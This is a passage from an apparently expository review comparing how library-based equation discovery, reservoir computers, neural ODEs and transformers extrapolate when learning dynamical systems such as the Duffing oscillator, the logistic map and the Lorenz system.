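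The library part can be wrong even when the two parts are separated cleanly on the data. In the right-hand valley, the quadratic closest to the true force is roughly 4x − 0.95x² − 3.16, but the true force has an x coefficient of 1 and no x² or constant term. An ideal split with a quadratic library would therefore give the library these wrong coefficients and leave the network to supply the difference from the true force. That difference reaches 25 in the left-hand valley, where the network has no training data.

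The gains also depend on clean data. On the pendulum, OrthoReg's advantage disappeared once measurement noise reached 0.1. The theorem behind the method guarantees only that, if training finds the best solution, a strong enough penalty makes the overlap small at the sampled states. It does not limit the network's output at other states, so a hybrid model loses the library's main advantage, which is that a finite list of coefficients determines the field everywhere.

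## Experiments in which neural networks fail to extrapolate

Gao and colleagues attribute neural networks' poor extrapolation to excessive expressive power, but there are other possible causes. The data may contain too little information about the test region, or the network's inductive bias may favour the wrong function among those that fit. These causes overlap, since a more flexible class needs more data to single out one function, but experiments can help separate them. If capacity is the problem, a smaller network of the same design should extrapolate better from the same data. If information is missing, adding data from the new region should help, but adding more from the old region should not. If the bias is unsuitable, changing the activation function or the inputs should help even at the same network size.

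### Activation functions far from the data

Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) prove in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that a tanh network with one input approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input grows in either direction. Each first-layer unit computes tanh(wx + b), which is always within 2e^(−2|wx + b|) of either 1 or −1. As these units level off, the second layer receives nearly constant inputs and levels off too, and so on up to the output. The same holds for sigmoid units, which level off at 0 and 1. The proof only covers inputs far away, although Dakhmouche and Gorji describe the flattening as happening at the border of the training domain. The rate of flattening depends on the weights. With b = 0 and x = 3, a unit with w = 2 is within 0.00002 of its limit of 1, while one with w = 0.1 has only reached 0.29.

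A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so its predictions along any ray out of the training region eventually follow a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that this happens close to the data. They fitted straight lines to trained networks' predictions along such rays, and the lines explained more than 99 per cent of the variation. They also proved, for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, that the slope along a ray approaches its final value at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin.

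The Duffing oscillator, whose force is x − 0.1x³, illustrates this for a vector field. Suppose two networks fit the force perfectly up to x = 4, where it is −2.4. Beyond that point, one continues with the same slope and the other stays constant. At x = 10, the first predicts about −25 and the second −2.4, but the true force is −90. Neither error comes from noise or from the number of weights.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) found in *Exactness at Inference* that a network using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, diverges on both sides of the training range, although GELU itself is nearly linear for large positive inputs and nearly zero for large negative ones. This is likely because a trained network contains some units that respond as the input increases and others that respond as it decreases.

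A straight continuation is correct if the true function is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that their infinitely wide network then recovers the function everywhere, given enough data, if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. Linear regression with d inputs needs only d independent, noise-free examples. For the network, the theorem with the smallest training set uses 2d examples, made up of d perpendicular inputs and their negatives. Examples with only positive x provide no information about units that are active only at negative x. In experiments, networks extrapolated linear functions badly when the training data restricted some inputs to one sign or held one input constant.

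This result supports part of the argument from expressive power, because the more flexible class needs more informative data to identify the same function. But it contradicts the argument's conclusion, since a network of unlimited width can extrapolate perfectly when its bias matches the target. Other activations gave similar results. Tanh networks extrapolated a tanh function well if the training range was wide enough, but they did not extrapolate other functions well. Among networks with the activation x², the larger class did extrapolate worse. Those with two layers of weights extrapolated a quadratic well, but those with four did not, because extra layers produce polynomials of higher degree.

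Dakhmouche and Gorji tried to improve extrapolation by summing sigmoid networks of different depths. The table gives the mean squared error outside the training range.

| target | standard network | sum of networks |
|---|---|---|
| sine | 1.172 | 0.082 |
| more complicated periodic function | 1.592 | 0.416 |
| quadratic | 0.218 | 0.149 |
| tanh | 0.0018 | 0.0076 |

The standard network did worse than always predicting zero, which would give an error of at most 1 for a sine between −1 and 1. The new design reduced the error fourteenfold, which is hard to explain if the standard network failed because the data lacked information. On the tanh target, however, the new design made the error four times larger. A standard sigmoid network already levels off as tanh does, so its bias happened to suit that target.

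A sum of sigmoid networks also approaches a constant, so the improvement on the sine cannot last indefinitely. On a series of electrical measurements, the new design reduced the error by 23 per cent over the shortest forecast window and by 1 per cent over the longest.

### A recurrent network on the pendulum equation

Gao and colleagues compared SINDy with their large GRU on the frictionless pendulum, whose acceleration is −sin x. They trained the GRU for 150 passes through the data, with inputs scaled between 0 and 1. They report that SINDy followed the motion much more closely, but they show this in only one plot and give no error figures. They attribute the GRU's worse performance to its "overly strong expressive power".

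The experiment does not isolate the effect of capacity. It used only one size of GRU, so it cannot show whether a smaller one would have done better. Also, if SINDy's library included a sine, as the example library in the same appendix does, the correct equation was a single entry in that library, whereas the GRU had to construct a similar rule from its own units.

Missing information may also have contributed. A frictionless pendulum repeats the same closed curve in state space, so a perfect forecast never leaves the measured states. But if the training data came from one trajectory, they don't cover the states beside that curve, where a small error can take the GRU's forecast. From one of those states, a frictionless pendulum would still swing forever, with a slightly larger or smaller amplitude. SINDy's equation reproduces this behaviour because the law −sin x conserves energy. A standard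 GRU has no built-in constraint that conserves energy, so its predicted swings can gradually grow or die away.

### A library inside a network

The paper's main comparison with other networks uses a 14-second video of a rod swinging on a nail. Gao and colleagues reduced it to 390 frames of 27 by 24 pixels and applied SINDy-SHRED, which works in three stages:

1. A GRU reads the recent history of a few fixed pixels, 100 in this case, and compresses it into a short list of internal variables. For the pendulum there is only one, z.
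2. A sparse library equation predicts how the internal variables change, using several small Euler steps per frame.
3. A second network, the decoder, turns the internal variables into a complete frame.

The training loss sums the error in the reconstructed frames, the mismatch between the GRU's next internal state and the library equation's prediction of it, and a penalty on the number of terms in the equation. Training begins with several library equations of different sparsity and regularly deletes small coefficients, so that the GRU's internal state and the equation can adapt to each other. For a forecast, the equation runs forward by itself and the decoder generates the frames.

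SINDy-SHRED is therefore a network with 44,000 parameters, and the library controls only how the network's internal state changes. It was compared with four video-prediction networks that learn the motion without a library. The table gives mean squared errors in thousandths.

| model | parameters | frames 0–100 | frames 100–200 | frames 200–275 | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 2,700,000 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
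| SimVP | 460,000 | 22.9 | 24.7 | 28.3 | 25.3 |
| PredRNN | 444,000 | 10.2 | 17.9 | 16.9 | 14.8 |
| ConvLSTM | 260,000 | 9.2 | 18.6 | 19.9 | 15.5 |
| SINDy-SHRED | 44,000 | 17.0 | 9.4 | 5.3 | 10.5 |

SINDy-SHRED has the lowest total error, 29 per cent below that of PredRNN, the next best model. Its advantage comes entirely from later frames. Over the first 100, its error is 1.7 times PredRNN's and 1.8 times ConvLSTM's. After about 120 frames, PredRNN's forecast collapses into an average of the whole video.

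SINDy-SHRED's error falls as the forecast gets longer, which is odd because forecast errors normally accumulate. One possible reason is that the real swings shrink, which makes later frames easier to predict. Another is that the model was trained on those frames. The paper describes all 390 frames as training data and doesn't mention keeping any part of this video back for testing, so the table may partly measure how well each model reproduces its training data.

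The models also received inputs of different lengths. SINDy-SHRED received 60 frames, or two seconds, which is slightly longer than one full swing. The other networks received 20 frames, about a third of a swing, and were trained to forecast only the next 20. With one video and one result per model, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from the library.

The results don't follow the number of parameters either. ResNet has six times as many parameters as SimVP but a lower error at every stage, and PredRNN has a lower total error than the smaller ConvLSTM. Koopman-SHRED, a version of the same design whose library contains only linear terms, is a more direct test of capacity. It didn't reproduce the finer details of the pendulum video well. On a video of water flowing past a cylinder, its mean squared error was 0.053, compared with 0.030 for the nonlinear library. The rest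 of the design was nearly the same, so the forecasts were worse because the smaller, linear function class had a larger approximation error.

The equation that SINDy-SHRED found for the pendulum also extrapolates badly in one important respect. Writing v for the rate of change of z, it is

dv/dt = −10.87 sin z + 0.48 sin v + 0.17v² − 0.06v³

Gao and colleagues interpret the last three terms as complicated friction. But at low speeds 0.48 sin v is close to 0.48v, which pushes in the direction of motion, so small swings in the printed equation double in about three seconds. The cubic term removes energy from larger swings, and the two effects balance at a peak speed of about 2.3. The model pendulum settles into a permanent swing of about 0.7 in z, or 40 degrees if z is the angle, whereas friction would bring a real pendulum to rest. The equation may still fit the video well while the swings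 are large, but over much longer times it gives the wrong kind of behaviour, despite having only four terms.

### Training on one basin of the Duffing oscillator

The experiments that Göring and colleagues ran on the Duffing oscillator separate the possible causes better. They trained three leading kinds of model on four trajectories from one basin:

- a reservoir computer with 500 units, of which only the 1,000 output weights were trainable
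- a neural ODE with two hidden layers of 40 tanh units, or 1,842 parameters
- a recurrent network built from ReLU units, with 1,116 parameters

Each model was trained 50 times and tested on a grid of starting states covering both basins. All three models reproduced the training trajectories but generally failed in the basin they had not been trained on. A common failure was to predict that trajectories starting there would end at the attractor in the training basin.

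Having too many parameters is unlikely to explain why these models fail, since the GRU in the pendulum test has roughly 2,000 to 4,000 times as many trainable weights. They were also large enough to represent both valleys, because the same designs learned both attractors when the training data included trajectories from both basins. Their statistical errors, which measure how much the time model trajectories spend in different places differs from that of the true system, were then between 0.0014 and 0.0027.

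In a test with the recurrent network, the error over the whole state space stayed high however much data came from the training basin, but fell quickly when the data came from both basins. This is what one would expect if data from one basin lacked information the network needed. But SINDy with a cubic library needs only one trajectory from one basin, so whether information is missing depends on what the user already knows about the equation. Göring and colleagues' second theorem shows that a general smooth vector field can match the true one in one basin and be wrong in another.

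The theorem does not explain why training selects a wrong model so often. To find out, Göring and colleagues first studied untrained recurrent networks with random weights. They ran each network from many starting states until its trajectories settled, then measured how widely the final states were spread. With the usual small initial weights, every network had a single resting state. Larger initial weights produced more attractors or more complicated ones, but made the networks almost impossible to train. Networks initialized the usual way are therefore biased towards a single attractor, and training on data from one basin does not push them to add a second.

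Networks also failed to extrapolate when training started from a correct solution. Researchers took 20 networks that had learned both basins and retrained each one 20 times, using data from only the first basin. The error in that basin hardly changed, but the error in the other rose about twentyfold. A similar loss of accuracy occurred in two chaotic systems with several attractors.

The shape of the training loss helps to explain this. For five of the good networks, the researchers counted the directions in which a small change in the weights raises the loss, lowers it or leaves it almost unchanged. With data from both basins, about 182 of the 504 directions were flat. Removing the second basin's data increased this to 311, so the weights could change in many more directions with almost no effect on the loss. The good networks were also not at minima, since some directions still lowered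 the loss slightly. Gradient descent could follow these directions away from a correct model while barely affecting its fit in the first basin.

Göring and colleagues also measured how far they could move the weights before the loss on a shared trajectory rose by 5 per cent. On average, this distance was shorter for networks trained on both basins than for those trained on one. Gradient descent with small random batches tends to find wide minima, so they suggest that it avoids the narrow minima of models that generalise. This is weaker evidence than the retraining experiment, because multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing another's by it can change the measured width of a ReLU network's minimum without changing any prediction.

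All three designs also failed on a three-variable chaotic system with two attractors. The neural ODEs did worst, and their forecasts diverged from many starting states. They used ReLU units instead of the tanh units of the Duffing test, which may have contributed. A ReLU network's vector field can grow linearly with distance and drive a trajectory away exponentially fast, while a tanh network's field levels off and can only push it away at a steady speed. But the two tests also used different systems and network sizes, so they do not isolate the effect of the activation function.

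These experiments show that standard training usually fails to find the second basin, not that every network must fail. Reservoir computers trained in a different way have since succeeded on the Duffing system.

### Equal losses, different predictions

Building physical knowledge into a network restricts the functions it can learn, but some of the remaining functions may still disagree outside the data. *Machine Learning Hamiltonian Dynamical Systems with Sparse and Noisy Data* (Thapar and Gupta, 2026) uses one network for kinetic energy and another for potential energy, then computes the motion with a numerical method designed for energy-conserving systems. The potential-energy network also takes a parameter of the system as input, which allows tests of extrapolation to new parameter values.

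In the relevant test, a particle moves in the potential

V(q) = αq²/2 + q⁴/4

This potential has a single valley at q = 0 when α is positive and two valleys, at q = ±√(−α), when α is negative. Thapar and Gupta trained networks at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then examined the learned potentials at zero and negative α. The networks had the same training data and differed only in their random initial weights. Their training and validation losses were very similar, and they did very well within the training range, but their predictions differed significantly at zero and negative α.

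It is easy to construct potentials that agree in this way. Suppose a network has learned the right formula for V, but with α replaced by

α − (α − 0.1)(α − 0.3)(α − 0.5)(α − 0.7)(α − 0.9)

This function equals α at all five training values and differs from it by at most 0.0012 between 0.1 and 0.9. At α = −0.5, however, it equals +0.31, so the network would predict one valley instead of two. The data cannot rule out this function, and neither can energy conservation, which applies to any potential. A library that allowed only terms proportional to α would rule it out.

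Networks trained without noise generally predicted the split into two valleys, at least qualitatively, and gave good results for small negative α. So their bias towards smooth continuations was useful close to the training range. With noisy training data, performance fell sharply outside that range but remained excellent inside it.

Neural networks also have difficulty extrapolating when they are placed inside a fixed equation. *Interpretable neural network system identification method for two families of second-order systems* (Gonzalez and Lara, 2025) used one network for friction and another for the restoring force. On a stick-slip system, where friction jumps as the motion changes direction, the neural version captured the motion, while the polynomial and sparse-library versions failed. An ordinary SINDy model without the fixed equation did far worse, and its simulations diverged. But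 the neural version could become inaccurate when a simulation went outside the range of positions or speeds in the data. Extending the learned curves as straight lines beyond that range reduced these errors.

Low training error did not show whether the fixed equation was right. Gonzalez and Lara fitted one model with friction that depends on position and another with friction that depends on speed. Both could have low training errors on the same data, but only the correct one reproduced the motion in a simulation. Simulating a model can therefore expose a wrong equation where measurements exist, but it cannot distinguish between Thapar and Gupta's networks there, because they all do well inside the training range.

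Disagreement among several trained networks can warn that a prediction is unreliable, as it would have in Thapar and Gupta's experiment. But networks can also agree on a wrong answer because they share a bias. Rocha and colleagues tested groups of networks on a wave whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. The groups gave wrong answers with high confidence on the 56.3 per cent of distant test points where the training data and the exact rule together determined the answer.

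## Neural networks that extrapolate without a library

The reservoir computers that Göring and colleagues trained on one valley of the Duffing oscillator failed to find the other valley, but Norton and colleagues succeeded with one that had 75 units instead of 500. Its ten training trajectories all ended in the left-hand valley. Given the first ten measurements of a new trajectory, covering about a tenth of a time unit, it usually predicted the correct valley, even when the ball ended in the right-hand one. It could do this from the ball's position alone. Most mistakes occurred near the borders between basins, where a tiny error changes the outcome.

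The result depended on where the training trajectories started. Norton and colleagues drew starting states at random from a square centred on the hilltop and kept those that led to the left-hand valley. They then tested the reservoir on positions and speeds between −10 and 10:

| training positions and speeds | result |
|---|---|
| −10 to 10 | finds both valleys |
| −8 to 8, or −6 to 6 | finds both valleys, but makes many errors for distant starts |
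| −4 to 4 | misses the right-hand valley and predicts a false resting state near x = 1.1 |

Adding more trajectories that started in a small square did not solve the problem. When the starting points were spread out to about 7 or beyond, reservoirs trained on one basin did as well as reservoirs trained on both.

### Training trajectories that surround the unseen valley

The ball's energy helps to explain these results. With position x and speed y, it is

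E = y²/2 − x²/2 + x⁴/40

Friction can only reduce the energy E, which is 0 for a ball at rest on the hilltop and −2.5 for one at rest on either valley floor, so a ball with negative energy can never cross the hill. Trajectories that end on the left therefore never enter the negative-energy region around the right-hand resting state. That region stretches from x = 0 to x = 4.5, with speeds up to 2.2 in either direction.

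Trajectories that settle on the left can still go around the unseen resting state in state space. A ball that leaves x = 0 at speed 7, for example, crosses the right-hand valley, turns at about x = 5.6, rolls back over the hill and settles on the left. Tracing the border between the basins backwards from the hilltop shows that a ball needs a speed of at least 6.2 at x = 0 to do this. In the smallest square, the training trajectories on the right of the hill all start out moving left, so they pass the resting state on one side only. The square from −6 to 6 includes starts such as x = 4, y = 5, from which the ball goes around the far side as well. The reservoir found the second valley in the cases where training paths could go most or all of the way around its resting state.

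This makes the task partly interpolation, because the training data surround the region the reservoir has to fill in. It is still harder than ordinary interpolation, because every training trajectory passes the position of the right-hand resting state at a speed above 2.2, and the model has to infer that a slow ball would stop there. The Duffing equation helps because its force depends only on position, so at any given position the same force acts on fast and slow balls. The errors at distant starts, where the training data don't surround the test states, are failures of extrapolation in the stricter sense.

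Norton and colleagues also tested the magnetic pendulum, the iron bob above three magnets. This took a reservoir of 2,500 units and 100 training trajectories, all ending at the same magnet. After two time units of position measurements, the reservoir predicted the correct magnet for 67 per cent of 90,000 starting points. Choosing the magnet nearest the bob at that moment was right 47 per cent of the time. With a quarter of the measurements, the reservoir's accuracy fell to 54 per cent. Near one of the magnets where no training trajectory ended, it predicted that the bob would keep moving in a small loop instead of stopping. But reservoirs trained on data from all three basins often did no better overall, so most of the errors are probably due to the finely interleaved basins. The bob can also swing past several magnets before it settles, so training data from one basin may again contain information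 about the others.

Neural ODEs show a similar pattern. In *An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems*, Ioannou, Liò and Cicuta (2026) trained small neural ODEs, with two hidden layers of 20 units, on noisy simulations of a pole hinged to a cart. They trained one model only on starting angles and speeds within a limited rectangle. Its error was also low at some starts outside the rectangle, which tended to lie on the same paths through state space as the training data. Any accurate vector field would predict well along those paths, so this result requires little extrapolation.

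Ioannou and colleagues trained a neural network on a model of bacteria adapting to a change in nutrients. The training data covered two improvements in nutrient quality, yet the network predicted the response to a deterioration with errors below 5 per cent. Taking 100 measurements an hour instead of 5 made no significant difference to the error over eight hours. They conclude that varied motion in the training data matters more than dense sampling.

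### A transformer that predicts period doubling

The logistic map allows a cleaner test of extrapolation to new parameter values. Its rule is

x(next) = r x (1 − x)

For r between 1 and 3, x settles to a single value. At r = 3 it begins to alternate between two values, and at r = 3.449 it begins to cycle through four. The period keeps doubling until chaos begins near r = 3.57, and the distance between successive doublings shrinks by a factor that approaches 4.6692, the Feigenbaum constant.

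*Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) reports experiments with a small transformer, a network that combines the items of a sequence through an operation called attention. The transformer had 8,304 parameters. In the main experiment it received r and the current x, and learned to predict the next x from data with r between 2 and 3. At larger values of r, its rollouts went through seven doublings, up to a cycle of 128 values:

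| new cycle length | true r | transformer's r |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0000 | 2.9692 |
| 4 | 3.4495 | 3.3927 |
| 8 | 3.5441 | 3.4849 |
| 128 | 3.5699 | 3.5103 |

The last three doublings give a ratio of 4.6687, compared with 4.6691 for the true map at the same stage. The doublings all come slightly too early.

Only r left its training range. In training, x started between 0.01 and 0.99, and the rollouts kept it between 0 and 1. The true map is also r times a fixed function of x, so a network extrapolates correctly if its output stays linear in r. The transformer's layers can multiply two internal values exactly, which suits this map. The training data were noise-free and contained more than 50 million steps.

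The ratio of 4.6687 does not show that the transformer learned the logistic equation. Under standard conditions, any family of smooth maps with a single hump produces the same constant if the top of the hump is parabolic. To test this, the researchers trained the same design on the family 1 − μx⁴, whose hump is flatter and whose constant is about 7.28. The network still learned a parabolic top, and they could verify only one period doubling. The agreement with the Feigenbaum constant is therefore partly due to the network's bias towards parabolic humps.

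Other tests show how robust the result is. When trained on r between 2 and 2.5, the one network they examined closely still went through at least six doublings, but the first came at r = 2.930. When they shuffled the values of r among the training trajectories, the doublings disappeared. Individual predictions could also be wrong. At r = 3.9, where the true map is chaotic, the fully trained network settled into a cycle of three. Better one-step predictions did not always improve long-run behaviour. Between 6,000 and 10,000 training updates, the one-step error at unseen values of r fell by 78 per cent, while the error in the long-run distribution of x nearly tripled.

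A library did far better than the transformer here. Least squares on the ten products of r and x up to degree three, which include the terms of the true map, gave an average Wasserstein distance of 0.002 at unseen values of r. Finite sampling alone produces about this much error. The distance was 0.028 for the transformer and 0.023 for a plain network of similar size. Polynomials up to degree seven did equally well on the map r sin(πx), which they cannot represent exactly. Again x stayed in the range of the data, so the polynomials did not have to extrapolate the sine.

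The researchers also trained larger transformers on the Lorenz system while varying the constant 28 in its second equation, usually called ρ. In one experiment they kept the network design and the number of trajectories fixed and changed only the training values of ρ. They then checked, for four starting states at each of ρ = 28 and 32, whether the forecast kept switching between the two lobes as the true trajectory does:

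| training values of ρ | forecasts that keep switching |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 of 8 |
| 1 to 13.9 | 0 of 8 |
| 13.9 to 24.1 | 8 of 8 |
| a mixture of all three | 8 of 8 |

Between 13.9 and 24.1, trajectories can wander chaotically between the lobes for a long time before they settle, so the training data can include much of the motion the network has to predict at ρ = 28. This range is also the closest to the test values, so the experiment does not separate the two advantages. Each row comes from a single trained network.

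### Transformers that miss a collapse

Zhai, Grebogi and Lai (2026), in *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*, found that transformers failed at a related task. They studied systems whose oscillations end in collapse once a parameter passes a threshold, such as a food chain in which the predator dies out. Each model learned from three parameter values below the threshold. The researchers then raised the parameter step by step until the model predicted a collapse. They compared transformers that had about a million parameters with reservoir computers that had at most 1,000 units:

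| system | true threshold | reservoir's threshold | transformer's threshold | transformer runs that predict collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| food chain | 0.9998 | 0.9999 | 1.150 | 38% |
| power system | 2.9898 | 2.9898 | 3.026 | under 1% |
| Ikeda map (light in an optical cavity) | 1.0027 | 1.0073 | none | 0% |

The reservoirs predicted a collapse in every run. For the food chain, the training values ranged from 0.97 to 0.99. The true threshold is 0.01 above the top of that range, and the transformer's estimate is 0.16 above it.

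Zhai and colleagues suggest, as a heuristic argument, that the cause is the architecture. A transformer computes the next value from a window of recent values, so it can forecast well by continuing the recent pattern of oscillation. A reservoir has an internal state that evolves by its own rule, and a change in the parameter can destroy its oscillations just as it destroys the real ones. The logistic-map experiment shows that this argument cannot apply to every transformer. A transformer that takes only the current x and r as inputs is a rule that maps each state to the next, and its long-run behaviour can change with r.

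The two experiments also posed different problems. The logistic-map transformer was trained on a continuous range of r and on starting values from the whole interval between 0 and 1. Zhai and colleagues' models were trained on three parameter values, with data mostly from the oscillations, and had to predict a fall to states outside those data. Their transformers also fitted the training conditions less well than the reservoirs did, with forecast errors thirteen times as large for the food chain. Transformers of other sizes did not solve the problem either, which counts against excess capacity as the main cause.

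### Restricting how a parameter enters the network

In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) study networks that learn several versions of a system at once, such as the Lorenz system at different values of ρ, and restrict how the weights can differ between versions. All versions share two sets of weights, w₀ and w₁, and each version has its own number l, called a *feature*, which gives its network the weights w₀ + l w₁. Training finds the features together with the shared weights, and the features often follow the real parameter. To predict the behaviour at a new ρ, the user fits a simple curve relating the learned features to ρ and reads off the value of l.

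One weakness of this design is that l can change all nine entries of the Jacobian, whereas ρ changes only one in the Lorenz equations, where it appears only in the product ρx. Trede and colleagues argue that training determines the one real effect but leaves the other eight entries' dependence on l unconstrained. Suppose one of those eight entries wrongly changes by 0.01 for each unit of ρ, and is correct in the middle of a training range from 5 to 22.5. Its error is then at most 0.09 within the range but 0.21 at ρ = 35. An error like this can shift an eigenvalue of the Jacobian enough to make a stable resting state unstable, or the reverse.

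The proof assumes that the data do not constrain the eight other entries. In practice, a false entry also changes the predicted motion at the training values of ρ, so it would be detectable with sufficiently varied data. It can go undetected if the trajectories visit few states or if noise hides its effect. Library models have the same identifiability problem, except that here the undetermined coefficients describe how the equation depends on ρ.

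The remedy is a lasso penalty on w₁ and a limit on its rank. The penalty does not apply to w₀, so the network can still represent a complicated dependence on the state. Trede and colleagues trained neural ODEs at 16 values of ρ between 5 and 22.5, where trajectories come to rest, and tested them up to 35. Networks trained without the penalty failed around the onset of chaos near ρ = 24.7, while those trained with it typically reproduced the chaotic behaviour well beyond the training range.

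A second weakness concerns the position of resting states. Take a network with one variable whose rate of change near a resting state is

(a₀ + l a₁)x + (b₀ + l b₁)

The resting state is at x = −(b₀ + l b₁)/(a₀ + l a₁), which approaches −b₁/a₁ as l grows, unless a₁ is zero. In the Lorenz system, however, the resting states keep moving outwards as ρ grows, with x = ±√(8(ρ − 1)/3). *Feature splitting* uses a separate feature for the constant terms that shift the field, so that the resting state can move independently of the Jacobian. The theorem behind this remedy assumes that l strengthens the Jacobian in every direction, which limits how general the theorem is, because real parameters often affect only a few entries.

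The test of feature splitting used the Selkov model, which describes oscillations in the breakdown of sugar:

dx/dt = −x + 0.1y + x²y

dy/dt = b − 0.1y − x²y

This system settles to rest when b is above 0.79, oscillates when b is between 0.42 and 0.79, and settles again below 0.42. Trede and colleagues trained their networks only on values of b from 0.8 to 1.1. Networks with split features predicted where the oscillations start and end. Networks with one feature did much worse, and adding a second feature helped only if it controlled the constant terms separately.

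Neither remedy alone was enough for both systems. On the Selkov model, adding the penalty to feature splitting did not consistently improve results. On the Lorenz system, the networks still diverged with splitting alone, and combining the two remedies gave the lowest error.

Networks that predict one time step ahead face a further limit. For dx/dt = −px and a step of 0.1, the true map multiplies x by

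e^(−0.1p) = 1 − 0.1p + 0.005p² − …

A network whose Jacobian is linear in the feature can match the first two terms but not the third. If the user tolerates an error of 0.01 in this factor, the predictions are reliable up to about p = 1.4, and halving the time step doubles that range. For the general case, Trede and colleagues estimate the error from the learned Jacobian J(l) as

R(l) = ½ (J(l) − I)²

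where I is the identity matrix. The reliable range consists of the values of l for which the size of R(l) stays within the tolerance. This is a rough guide, because it ignores higher-order terms and includes parts of the second-order term that the network can represent. In the Lorenz and Selkov systems, the second-order part that the network cannot represent happens to be zero, so these systems are a poor test of the limit.

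### Foundation models and unseen systems

Some networks can forecast systems that were not in their training data. *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (Hemmer and Durstewitz, 2025) introduced DynaMix, a network with about 10,000 parameters trained on 34 systems. Given a short recording of a new system, DynaMix continues it without further training. It reproduces the shape of the attractor and the long-run statistics better than general time-series models.

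A much simpler rule can do something similar. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, reduced DynaMix step by step to a rule with two adjustable numbers and found that its results were still highly competitive. If the rule has to reproduce the recording exactly, only one number, α, remains:

next state = c′ + α(z − c)

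Here z is the current state, c is the nearest state in the recording, and c′ is the state that followed c. With α = 0, the rule copies the recording, which large time-series models such as Chronos also tend to do. Copying eventually repeats the same cycle, so it cannot reproduce chaos. Other values of α control how quickly the forecast approaches or leaves the recorded path. Hemmer and colleagues found that training for accurate one-step predictions often leads to copying, and that they had to train on long-run statistics to recover chaotic behaviour.

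The rule extrapolates to longer times but not to new regions of state space. If α is between −1 and 1, each step brings the state closer to the recorded path. With a recording from one valley of the Duffing oscillator, every forecast would therefore move towards that recording, wherever the forecast started. An unseen system can be an easy test when the recording already contains the part of the vector field that the forecast needs. Zhai and colleagues found that pretrained models were poor at predicting collapse, which the recording does not contain.

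### Why some networks succeed

Norton and colleagues suggest that reservoirs may extrapolate because their regression gives the smallest weights when many exact fits exist. But their Duffing reservoir had 75 weights for each predicted variable and 4,960 data points, and the pendulum reservoir had 2,500 weights and 47,600 points. With so many more data points than weights, there were not many exact fits to choose from. The regression's penalty could still keep weights small where the data hardly determine them. But the same reservoir design with the same penalty missed the second valley when the training trajectories started too close together, so a preference for small weights is not enough to ensure extrapolation.

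Smoothness explains some of the successes better. The logistic map, the Lorenz field and the Duffing force are all smooth, and networks that continue smoothly can approximate them a little way outside the data. The map with the flatter hump shows that smooth continuation can also give the wrong answer.

The evidence for varied data is stronger, because several experiments changed the data and kept the model fixed. The same kind of reservoir reproduced the second valley when it was trained on a wider range of starting states, and the same transformer reproduced chaotic switching when it was trained on a different range of ρ. Capacity cannot explain these differences. But varied data often help by bringing the training trajectories closer to the states that the model has to predict, so the model has to extrapolate less.

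Trede and colleagues' results support a narrower version of Gao and colleagues' argument. Flexibility in how a network depends on ρ is harmful when the data barely constrain that dependence. Removing this flexibility helps, even if the network remains very flexible in how it depends on the state. The overall expressive power of the model class therefore matters less than whether the data determine the part of the function that the forecast uses.

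*Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* includes a small test on the Lorenz system of whether larger networks extrapolate worse from the same data, with one network trained per configuration. With 2,048 training trajectories, doubling the width from 64 to 128 units increased the number of parameter settings at which forecasts stayed finite from 2,155 to 2,225 out of 2,304. With 8,192 trajectories, the same change reduced the number from 1,945 to 1,173, even though the wider network fitted held-out data from the training range better.
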